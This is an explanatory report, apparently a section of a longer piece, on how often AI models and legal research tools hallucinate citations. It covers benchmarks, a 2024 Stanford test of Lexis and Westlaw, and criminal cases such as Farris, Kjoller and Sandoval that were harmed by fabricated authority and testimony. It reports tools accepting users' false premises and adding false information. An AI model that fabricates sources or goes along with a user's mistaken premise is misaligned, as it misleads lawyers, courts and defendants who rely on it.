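Courts receive whole documents, so the more practical figure is the chance that a brief contains at least one false citation. If each of the eight models answered the 92 prompts once, they wrote 736 documents averaging about eleven citations each, so ten citations per brief is realistic.

At GPT-5.1's rate, the formula given earlier puts the chance for a ten-citation brief at 49%. For the best GPT-4o release, it gives:

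1 − (1 − 0.0123)^10 = 1 − 0.884 = 11.6%

Both figures assume that errors are independent, although real errors tend to cluster. At a 6.57% error rate, a brief with ten citations contains an average of 0.657 false ones. The share of briefs with at least one false citation can therefore range from 6.57%, if every brief is either entirely false or entirely sound, to 65.7%, if no brief contains more than one false citation.

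| Model | False citations | Faulty briefs, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 94.4% | 25% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, best release | 1.23% | 11.6% | 1.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 49.3% | 6.6% | 65.7% |

Even an accurate model is risky for long briefs. If 1.23% of its citations are false and the errors are independent, a brief with 56 citations has about a 50% chance of containing at least one false citation. The longest of the real appeal briefs that Liu and colleagues collected for a separate test of citation-checking software had over 1,000 citations.

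### Statutes and precedents in the Japanese bar exam

Statutes seem to be easier for models than cases are. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) tested three models on 21 questions from the written part of the exam, set between 2021 and 2023. Each question describes a long series of events and asks for a reasoned legal argument. The models were GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, in versions from February 2024 to April 2025. Each model answered every question three times, once from the question alone, once with sample answers, and once with sample answers and the text of relevant statutes.

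A law school graduate then marked every mention of a statute or precedent in the 189 answers. A mention counted as hallucinated if its name or number didn't match a real source, or if it misquoted the source. Of the 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were hallucinated, as were 381 (14.8%) of the 2,575 mentions of statutes.

Criminal procedure, which includes the rules on arrest and evidence, was the worst of the seven subjects, with 41.4% of all mentions hallucinated, compared with 16.0% for the penal code. Part of the difference may come from the mix of sources, because the counts by subject combine statutes and precedents. A subject in which answers relied more on precedents would look worse for that reason alone.

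The model that wrote better answers also invented far more sources, so the quality of an argument was a poor guide to the model's reliability. Working from the question alone, o3 mentioned about 32 sources per answer, of which about 11 were hallucinated, while GPT-4o mentioned about five and hallucinated fewer than one. The law faculty who graded the answers gave o3 an average of 29.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o 16.2.

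Supplying the statutes cut Claude 3 Opus's hallucination rate from 17.6% to 5.1% and o3's from 30.8% to 22.8%, compared with supplying sample answers alone. All these figures come from one person's marking of three models that are now old, so the 66.9% can't be used to predict how a current model would handle Japanese precedents, let alone American ones.

### When the database is wrong

Every rate in this section depends on a record of what exists. If the record is incomplete, genuine citations look false. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, measured how large this effect can be. He put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to four commercial models and checked the statutes they cited against two versions of a database of statutes mentioned in Ukrainian court decisions. The first version was built from about 467,000 citation records and the second from 331 million.

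When checked against the small version of the database, 15% to 21% of each model's citations appeared to be hallucinated. When the same 400 answers were checked against the large version, the range was 0.1% to 1.1%. An official register of legislation confirmed that all 54 of the different citations the small database had rejected were real. The large database rejected only four. Two of them named articles that did not exist, one was a real article that no court in the database had cited, and Ovcharov could not classify the last, which may have been repealed. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first with the small database and third with the large one, but the differences between models were not statistically reliable in either case.

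American case law has the same problem on a smaller scale. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots to draft for them. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of these, about 10%, mostly because they used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. If a model's genuine citations were missing at the same rate, a study that relied on CourtListener alone would report a true fabrication rate of 1.23% as about 11%. The lookup in Westlaw guards against this error.

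### The newest measurements

Studies from 2026 cover newer models, but none repeats the drafting experiment. Models without search still recall American cases poorly. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested 20 models on about 24,000 tasks built from 1,000 real judicial opinions. Even the strongest models scored below 7 out of 100 at finding or completing a citation from memory. Inviting the models to express uncertainty reduced confident false answers but did not eliminate them. In the Thai test of November 2026 described earlier, the best models almost never cited a law or section that did not exist, but that test covered legislation rather than case law.

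Web search makes chatbots more accurate, but the measured improvement depends on what researchers count. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a test of July 2025 products by the testing company Vals AI, in which ChatGPT, with web search on by default, reached 80% accuracy on legal research questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, compared the same model with and without search in multi-turn conversations about law, medicine, academic research and programming. They told the models to cite sources for their claims, and an automated checker then opened those sources. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated at a rate of about 60% without search and about 30% with it.

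Those two figures are averages over all four subjects, not rates for law. They are also far higher than GPT-5.1's 6.57%, partly because Fan and colleagues counted a claim as hallucinated if its source was real but did not support it. This was the kind of error that persisted when the models could search.

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) reports the highest error rate. The researchers gave models legal search tools and 3,414 questions, mostly on Chinese law. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made at least one error in 89% to 92% of their attempts. This rate is a poor guide to how often models invent cases, because it covers 27 kinds of error, including missed exceptions, wrong deadlines and misread search results. The researchers also chose hard questions, including a multiple-choice or similar question only if six other models had failed it on all four tries.

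No one appears to have published a measurement of false case citations, with or without search, for models released since mid-2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. The most recent rate for American court documents is still the 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a free model from late 2025.

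## Legal research products that retrieve documents before answering

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, dominate American legal research. In late 2023, both began selling retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search the company's own database for documents so that the model doesn't depend on its memory. Retrieval makes the model less likely to invent a case, because it has real ones to work from, but does much less to stop it from citing a real case for a claim the case doesn't support.

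### From the question to a cited answer

A RAG system first searches for documents that resemble the question. It may match keywords, or it may turn the question and every document into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and pick the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. It then adds the retrieved text to the prompt, and the LLM writes an answer with links to the sources. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an open-book exam. A model asked what year *Brown v. Board of Education* was decided can read the answer in the retrieved record.

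The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, also asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision from Virginia by a different judge. The search probably retrieved it because the plaintiff was called William Luther and the short text contains the word "judge" nine times. The model then based its answer on that document.

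Searching by similarity is a particular problem in law, where similar words can have unrelated meanings. The "moral wrong doctrine" concerns people who commit a morally wrongful act while mistaken about the facts. Asked to define it, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about a different legal term, "moral turpitude". The most useful case may also share few words with the question. Given a bar exam question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence.

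The model can misread a document even when it retrieves the right one. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* had recognised the federal statute on supervised release (monitoring after prison) as unconstitutional. The defendant made that argument, and the court rejected it.

A document can also be relevant and accurately summarised but no longer be the law. Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.*, a California decision that allowed police to search a car without a warrant for a driver's missing documents, as good law, and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. A defence lawyer who trusted that answer might give up a sound objection to a search. Other answers relied on the wrong court or the wrong statute. For this reason, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging whether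 a source supports the claim in the relevant place and at the relevant date and stage of the case.

As with general chatbots, a mistake in the question can also mislead the tool. Justice Ginsburg joined the majority in *Obergefell*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, but when the researchers asked why she had dissented, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and added more false information.

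### A bankruptcy deadline

One answer from Westlaw's tool combined several of these failures. It was about the deadline for asking a bankruptcy court to rule that a particular debt survives the bankruptcy. According to the answer, a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure states that such deadlines are jurisdictional. A court has no power to hear a claim that misses a jurisdictional deadline, even if the other side never objects.

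Rule 4007 contains no such paragraph. Magesh and colleagues traced the claim to a 1996 bankruptcy court decision, which the search had apparently retrieved. The tool attributed the decision's content to the rule, a more authoritative source. The decision is probably no longer good law, because the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* in 2004 that deadlines under a related rule are not jurisdictional.

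A lawyer who checked this answer only by confirming that Rule 4007 exists would have found no error. Reading the rule would have shown that the paragraph is not in it, but the lawyer would still have needed *Kontrick* to learn that the claim itself was probably false.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as overruled. If so, users would see the rule without the flag that would have warned them about it.

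### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw

These examples come from the first preregistered test of commercial legal research tools, which is also the source of the 17% to 33% range mentioned earlier. Magesh and colleagues registered their questions on 22 March 2024, before running them, so that they could not later keep only the ones that tripped up the tools. The 202 questions fell into four groups:

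- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam practice
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or date, such as points on which appeal courts disagree
- 22 questions with a false premise, including a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels
- 30 factual questions, such as who wrote an opinion

One of three graders marked each answer by hand. An answer was *accurate* if it was correct and its main claims had valid citations. It was *incomplete* if the tool declined to answer, or answered correctly but without citations. It was *hallucinated* if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support the claim. A fourth grader, who had only the written instructions, also marked 48 of the answers and chose the same category as the original grader 85.4% of the time.

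The last column below is calculated from the other figures and leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mainly by answering much less often. It searched only practice guides written by Thomson Reuters lawyers, so it often lacked the material for an answer.

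All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no database to search. But when they gave a direct answer, the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. Even that comparison may favour the legal tools, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, which gave Westlaw's tool more chances to make a mistake. If every word carried the same risk, a tool that hallucinated in 17% of 219-word answers would do so in about 26% of 350-word answers. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two products' hallucination rates.

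The causes also differed. This table shows how often each one contributed to a hallucinated answer. An answer could have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's most common problem was failing to find the right documents, while Westlaw's tool more often misread documents that seemed relevant. Better search would therefore help Westlaw's tool less than Lexis+ AI. False premises caused few errors, and the tools answered questions containing them more accurately than any other group of questions. The Ginsburg question was a trial run and did not count towards the results.

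### The companies' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's main research tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the main tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) describes the criticism that followed. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at a law firm, put the Ginsburg question to Westlaw's main tool and got a correct answer. Thomson Reuters said Practical Law was the wrong product for this kind of research and gave the researchers access to Westlaw's main tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

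Mike Dahn, who ran Westlaw's product management, responded in a post for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy. The tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

Dahn's 90% and the 42% from Magesh and colleagues could both be right, because they come from different questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and do not present their rates as an estimate for everyday use. But Dahn's post included neither the questions nor the grades, so outsiders could not check his figure.

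LexisNexis also reported a much lower error rate in its own analysis. Its product chief, Jeff Pfeifer, told LawSites that Lexis+ AI delivers "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that each link leads to a real document. The *Luther v. Locke* answer would pass by that definition. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* nonetheless promoted the study's finding that the tool was more than three times as accurate as Ask Practical Law AI.

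The strongest objection to the study today is its age. LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing the old one. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study does not cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or the version of Westlaw's CoCounsel released in August 2025.

In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Damien Charlotin, who maintains a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, calls people who cite the study against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe." In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave the 17% to 33% range, in the present tense, as the rate at which legal RAG systems hallucinate.

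Charlotin is right that the figures no longer describe the products on sale. He thinks it is equally foolish to believe that newer tools never hallucinate, and he found that most vendors have stopped promising this. LexisNexis, for example, replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title of a blog post once called "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations".

### Tests since 2024

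Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, is the best-known later test and the source of the 80% accuracy score for ChatGPT mentioned earlier. It compared three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. It didn't include the two market leaders, so it doesn't show how much they have improved. Law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, supplied 200 questions typical of private practice. Vals AI collected the AI answers in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

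Half of each score depended on accuracy, 40% on the quality of the cited sources and 10% on presentation. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On average, the legal products did no better than ChatGPT on accuracy but scored six points higher on citing sources. Scores fell by an average of 14 points when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

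Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, so an answer could lose points for an omission or a small slip. An accuracy score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 20% of answers were hallucinated. The lawyers tended to write shorter answers, which may have left out items on the graders' list. The questions named the jurisdiction whose law the products should search, which made retrieval easier.

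Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. LexisNexis had withdrawn from an earlier Vals report on other legal tasks, and told Artificial Lawyer that a product upgrade had made the analysis out of date. Vals AI also discloses that at least one of the tested companies is a customer.

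*Benchmarking Legal RAG*, a Stanford study (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), tested newer tools from both market leaders on a narrower task. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state has a given unemployment insurance rule. The correct answers came from a survey that government lawyers take more than six months to compile. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%.

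The two products failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the rules listed in the government survey, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Asked whether Alaska can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, it answered yes and cited unrelated sections of the law. Lexis+ AI gave fewer wrong "yes" answers but found only 29% of the rules, so a lawyer relying on it could wrongly conclude that a state has no rule.

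These scores may be too low. The government lawyers had missed some rules, and correcting their survey raised the accuracy of a third tool, STARA, from 83% to 92%. Afane and colleagues, some of whom had helped build STARA, did not make the same corrections for the commercial products. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background information they gave it.

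An August 2026 test shows how much the search stage matters. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight experimental systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four models, on 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support, depending on the system and the body of law.

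GPT-5 had the lowest rates when it used a keyword search, at 20% of answers on data protection and 8% on civil law. With an embedding-based search, its rates were 36% and 22%. The 8% figure may be unreliable, because the study also reports that 17% of the keyword-search system's civil-law answers contained a contradicted claim, and the 8% should include such answers.

Das and colleagues wrote another 142 questions with the help of legal experts, and the questions with a false premise produced high hallucination rates. In the 2024 test, the tools had handled false premises relatively easily. The difference may come from the questions or the systems, but either way the earlier result is not a safe guide to other products.

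None of these tests focused on criminal law, where the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of American public defenders, quotes a participant who described asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The participant said a tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a decision, but "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it says".

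### *United States v. Farris*

The same kind of error appeared in a federal appeal by John Farris, who had pleaded guilty in a Kentucky drug-trafficking case. Farris was challenging the trial judge's finding that he had played a leading role, which raised the offence level used to calculate his recommended sentence. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer who was to be paid from public funds, wrote his briefs.

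In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit judges became suspicious when they saw that the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform. The judges found that three quotations did not appear in the sources cited for them, and they could find nothing similar in any other relevant source. The brief attributed one quotation to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines and the other two to earlier decisions of the same court.

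The briefs also misstated the holdings of those two decisions. The main brief described *United States v. Washington* as reversing a similar increase on similar facts, but the court had upheld the increase. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did set aside an increase, but over a counting question that was irrelevant to Farris. The brief quoted the *Anthony* court as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, when the defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor.

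The quotations were fabrications and the misstated holdings were misgrounding, although every cited source was real.

The judges ordered Howe to explain himself. He replied that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and that he had then spent six hours on it. He had repeated the process for the reply brief. Howe accepted that AI had generated the errors and that he had failed to check the draft properly. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and he had not used it this way for an appeal before. He had never been disciplined in his 40-year career.

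The opinion does not establish why CoCounsel produced the false quotations or whether it had retrieved the two decisions. One case cannot show how often the product makes such errors, but this one shows that a dedicated legal product released after the 2024 study could still contribute to serious errors in a criminal appeal. The judges cited Magesh and colleagues when they warned lawyers to be careful even with tools from trusted providers.

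On 3 April 2026, the court denied Howe any payment for the appeal and removed him from the case. It referred him to its chief judge for possible discipline and sent the opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association. It did not rule on Farris's sentence. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

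## Invented law and invented testimony in criminal cases

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Roberto Mata sued the airline, alleging that a metal service cart had injured his knee on a flight. His lawyers filed a brief written with ChatGPT that cited made-up cases, and Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, according to The Deep Dive's *New York Judge Fines Lawyers Who Used ChatGPT To Create Legal Brief*. In a criminal case, the same mistake can affect whether someone stays in jail. The defendant's own lawyer made it in *United States v. Farris*, and prosecutors made it in Nevada County, California.

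### Kyle Kjoller's petition for release

In August 2025, Kyle Kjoller was in jail awaiting trial on a gun charge because he could not afford bail, according to Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief*. On 20 August, his lawyers petitioned California's Court of Appeal for habeas corpus, a procedure in which a court reviews whether a detention is lawful. The lawyers came from the county public defender's office and Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit that challenges pretrial detention. They relied on *In re Humphrey*, a 2021 California Supreme Court decision that bars judges from jailing people before trial only because they can't afford bail.

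Madison Maxwell, a deputy district attorney in her first job after law school, wrote the prosecution's response, which the office filed on 4 September. It cited eight cases, three of which did not exist, according to *California Courts Send Clear Message*, an article by the law firm Jenner & Block. *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*, by Kjoller's lawyers (Santina, White and colleagues, 2026), gives the fullest account, listing the errors and quoting the office's filings. The brief presents one side of the dispute, but the office has since conceded the errors themselves.

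Kjoller's lawyers looked up the volume and page numbers given for the three nonexistent cases. They found a decision about whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon, a dispute over an arbitration clause, and a decision about uninsured motorists. The response also misdescribed real cases and twice cited a section of the state constitution for a point it does not address. Maxwell had declared under penalty of perjury that she had read the document and that its contents were true.

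The office had already received a warning. On 8 August, another deputy, Amelia Vogt, had filed a brief opposing Kalen Turner's request to exclude evidence from his drug case. The brief attributed quotations to four cases, but they appear in no case. The judge noticed, and at a hearing on 28 August raised the problem with Lydia Stuart, the office's second-in-command. Stuart later declared that the office immediately warned its prosecutors not to rely on AI and told them to check their earlier filings. Maxwell's response to Kjoller has the date 28 August next to her signature, but the office did not file it until a week later.

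Kjoller's lawyers eventually identified six faulty briefs in four cases. Two of the defendants, Taylor McGrath and Alvin Mosley, had asked for mental health diversion, which allows some defendants to receive treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. The response to McGrath cited 12 cases and constitutional provisions, only one of which both existed and was cited accurately throughout. The dates below come from Santina and colleagues.

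| Brief | Filed | Who found the errors | Days from filing to full correction or request to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, evidence | 8 August 2025 | Judge | 20 |
| McGrath, diversion | 13 August 2025 | Defence | 145 |
| Kjoller, detention | 4 September 2025 | Defence | 176 |
| Mosley, diversion | 11 September 2025 | Defence | 126 |
| McGrath, amended | 13 November 2025 | Defence | 53 |
| Mosley, amended | 13 November 2025 | Defence | 63 |

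In two amended briefs meant to fix the originals, Maxwell removed an invented quotation but still cited the case for a point it does not discuss, and she replaced a nonexistent case with a real one that does not support the argument. These changes replaced fabrication with misgrounding, which would have made the briefs more convincing to anyone who checked only whether the cases existed.

### The office's changing explanations

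Kjoller's lawyers reported the errors to the Court of Appeal on 17 September and asked for sanctions. The next day, Stuart and Maxwell called Thomas Angell, the acting public defender. According to Angell, Stuart first told him the cases were real lower-court decisions, then that they were real civil cases Maxwell had cited by mistake because she was working too fast. He also recalled that she asked him to withdraw the motion and suggested that filing it had been unethical. Stuart describes the exchange as "inquisitive" and says she only noted that an unfounded motion for sanctions can itself lead to sanctions.

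Maxwell offered other explanations. On 23 September, she told the Court of Appeal that her "errored citations belong to real cases". The next day, she told one of Kjoller's lawyers that she had been reading several cases in different browser tabs and had mixed up their names and numbers. At a hearing in McGrath's case on 6 November, she told the judge that she had typed a nonexistent case name herself, put quotation marks around text she meant to italicise, and copied another citation from a different brief without checking it. By the end of March 2026, the office had not identified that brief.

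The browser-tab explanation would mean that Maxwell had been reading about uninsured motorists and a scooter company's contractor while working on criminal cases. Santina and colleagues point out that the office never explained why. The evidence is circumstantial, but AI use would explain the same pattern more simply. Nearly every page of a published series of decisions belongs to some case, so a model that invents a plausible volume and page number will usually cite an unrelated case.

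In November, District Attorney Jesse Wilson acknowledged that AI had caused the errors in Turner's brief but denied that it had caused those in Kjoller's. ABA Journal's *1 prosecution brief had AI hallucinations, but other issues were human error* reports that his office blamed human error for the inaccurate citations in two other briefs. The office also appointed an AI policy coordinator and adopted an AI policy that month. On 17 November, Stuart told the trial court that the errors in the McGrath and Mosley briefs "have been corrected", but some remained until January.

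### The Supreme Court's order and the office's admission

The Court of Appeal denied sanctions on 19 September and again on 20 October, and Kjoller's lawyers then asked the California Supreme Court to intervene. Twenty-two academics supported the request in the *Kjoller v. Superior Court Scholars Amicus Letter* (2025), warning that false legal authority could lead to wrongful convictions and unjustified detention, whether or not AI had produced it.

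On deterrence, the California Public Defenders Association argued that a prosecutor's invented citation may go unnoticed because criminal cases often move quickly and with few resources. It said a defence lawyer who does notice may hesitate to complain, because they will face the same prosecutors in other cases. The association also pointed to *People v. Alvarez* (2025), in which another California appeal court sanctioned a defence lawyer who admitted citing fabricated authority and apologised. Nevada County's prosecutors, by contrast, had denied wrongdoing and, until then, avoided sanctions.

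On 14 January 2026, six justices of the California Supreme Court voted to send the matter back to the Court of Appeal. According to the *Supreme Court Minutes* (2026), they directed that court to cancel its October decision and order the district attorney to show why the Court of Appeal should not impose sanctions. They also allowed it to appoint a referee to hear evidence and make findings of fact. The Supreme Court did not decide whether anyone had used AI or whether the district attorney's office deserved a penalty.

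The office responded on 27 February, conceding that the Kjoller brief contained "all the markings" of errors made by generative AI. The phrase comes from *United States v. Hayes* (2025), a decision against a lawyer who had called a fictitious case an inadvertent citation error. Government Technology's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors* describes the filing as fairly contrite. Wilson wrote that the office had not been fully prepared for the risks of generative AI. The office had taken one prosecutor off all casework, and it blamed two deputies for the faulty filings, which it dated to about four weeks in August and September 2025.

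The office also reported that it had reviewed 18 months of briefs and found only "minor or non-substantive citation issues" that did not appear to come from AI. Santina and colleagues objected that it had not disclosed how many briefs it reviewed, who reviewed them or how they decided which errors came from AI. The objection is strong because the office had previously attributed errors in the Kjoller brief to human mistakes, and an audit that relied on the same judgement could miss the same kind of error.

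Maxwell resigned in May 2026. In August, she filed a sworn declaration that differed sharply from her earlier denials that she had used AI in Kjoller's case. According to *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026), a report for the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, she claimed that a supervisor refused to let her immediately report the errors and apologise for them. She also stated that Stuart had urged prosecutors to use AI without giving them a policy or training, and that she had used it to edit documents without knowing that it could insert nonexistent cases. She said she could not tell which errors came from AI, which from her own drafting and which from the effects of her diabetes.

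The allegations in the declaration come from someone who was arguing against sanctions on herself, and the office did not immediately respond to CalMatters. Even so, the declaration makes the office's earlier explanations harder to accept. It also shows that a lawyer can lose track of where an error came from, which is a reason to keep drafts and records of prompts.

Days later, the Court of Appeal decided to appoint a referee to take evidence on sanctions. In September, CBS News' *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI* (2026) still described the use of AI as alleged. The referee does not appear to have published any findings since.

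### What happened to Kjoller

Despite the false citations, the Court of Appeal issued a *Palma* notice on 29 September 2025, 25 days after the prosecution's response. Such a notice warns the parties that the court may grant a petition without a full hearing. According to Santina and colleagues, the court had agreed that Kjoller's detention violated *Humphrey*. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court orders sanctions hearing about DA's alleged AI briefing* (2026) explains that the trial court then reversed itself and held a new bail hearing. The Court of Appeal dismissed the petition as moot, meaning there was nothing left for it to decide.

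No one has established that the faulty citations kept Kjoller in jail longer. A response with accurate citations would also have opposed his petition, and the court might have taken just as long to consider it. He was later convicted at trial of illegally possessing firearms, but that verdict has no bearing on whether his earlier detention, the only subject of the faulty brief, was lawful.

The effects on other people are clearer. Angell said under oath that the courts had postponed McGrath's and Mosley's cases for long periods while the lawyers argued over the citations. Kjoller's lawyers had asked for $23,000 for the time they spent uncovering the errors in his case. Angell's office had seven deputy public defenders and about half the district attorney's budget, so it might not have pursued the errors as far without help from Civil Rights Corps.

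Lawyers defending Alabama's prison system also filed invented citations, in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, had sued over repeated stabbings that he blamed on the system's failure to protect him. A lawyer at Butler Snow, the firm defending the system's former commissioner, used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions and did not check them. Judge Anna Manasco concluded that fines were not deterring this kind of misconduct, so she publicly reprimanded three of the firm's lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

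### Invented witnesses in Oscar Sandoval's appeal

In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT invented part of the trial. Oscar Sandoval was convicted at trial of murdering the mother of his children and received a life sentence in 2025. Stephen Aarons, a private lawyer in Santa Fe, took on the appeal.

Aarons told the New Mexico Supreme Court on 21 August 2026 that he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, presuming it would produce "a bulletproof summary". He then filed a brief that drew on ChatGPT's account of the trial (*Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, Reuters, via KSL).

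Four of the witnesses in the brief did not exist. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), citing the court's order, lists them as Officer Michelle Amarillo, Officer Sanchez, Manal Al-Jibury and Teresa Marquez. The brief also attributed invented testimony to three real people, Danny Stanton, Linda Stanton and Mariah Chavez. Some of this testimony concerned the gunman's appearance, such as the claim that he wore dark pants and a white shirt. The brief misrepresented two real decisions of the court hearing the appeal as well.

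Some of the false testimony could have hurt Sandoval. His own lawyer's brief cited invented testimony from Danny Stanton that Sandoval had threatened him. Errors in an appeal brief can harm the side that files it, and a lawyer who checks only the helpful passages could miss the most damaging ones.

In September, the court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. It found that he had shown "a lack of remorse and a lack of concern for his client". Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful, that he had made an honest mistake and that he had not understood how much AI could hallucinate. Explaining the error to the justices at the hearing, he said, "I didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings", according to *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court* (Olaque, 2026).

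Aarons also admitted that he had not told Sandoval about the false statements or his failure to check them. Kim Chavez Cook, a public defender, took over the appeal on 2 September, and it was still pending on 11 September. The contempt order did not decide whether Sandoval's conviction should stand. Like Farris, Sandoval had to wait while a new lawyer started work on his case.

### Why a false record is harder to catch

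Anyone can look up a published case, and if a good database has no match, the case probably doesn't exist. The search takes a minute or two, and software can do much of it.

Usually only the lawyers, the court and a few others have a copy of a trial transcript. Software that compares citations with a database of published decisions cannot check whether a witness described a white shirt, so someone has to read the transcript. If a brief cites 20 cases and describes a trial with a 1,500-page transcript, looking up the cases at two minutes each takes 40 minutes, while reading the transcript at two minutes a page takes 50 hours.

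Invented witnesses are easier to catch than invented testimony attributed to a real witness, because a transcript usually lists the people who testified. To confirm that a real witness never made a statement, a reader has to check everything that witness said, including any second appearance. Page references make checking much faster, but if the cited page does not contain the statement, the reader still has to find out whether the model invented the testimony or only gave the wrong page.

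People who attended the trial are the most likely to notice an error from memory, but the lawyers on either side of the appeal may not have been there, and the appeal judges were not. The defendant was there, so sending him the draft would be an easy extra check, though he might not remember every answer.

Kalai and Vempala argue that software could remove unsupported statements from a summary, but this helps only if someone runs the check, and Aarons did not. It is unclear why ChatGPT invented the testimony. The transcript may have been too long for the model to process at once, or some of it may have been missing. Mistakes in the computer-generated transcript could explain a garbled name, but they are unlikely to explain four extra witnesses.

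No published study appears to measure how faithfully current models summarise full criminal trial transcripts. Researchers and governments have tested summaries of shorter records, such as interviews, but low error rates there would not guarantee reliable trial summaries. Longer summaries are more likely to contain a false statement, just as briefs with more citations are more likely to contain a false one. If each statement had a 0.5% chance of being false and the errors were independent, a 200-statement summary would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Serious inventions can reach a state's highest court, as they did in Sandoval's appeal, but one case can't establish how often this happens.

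### What a count of court decisions can measure

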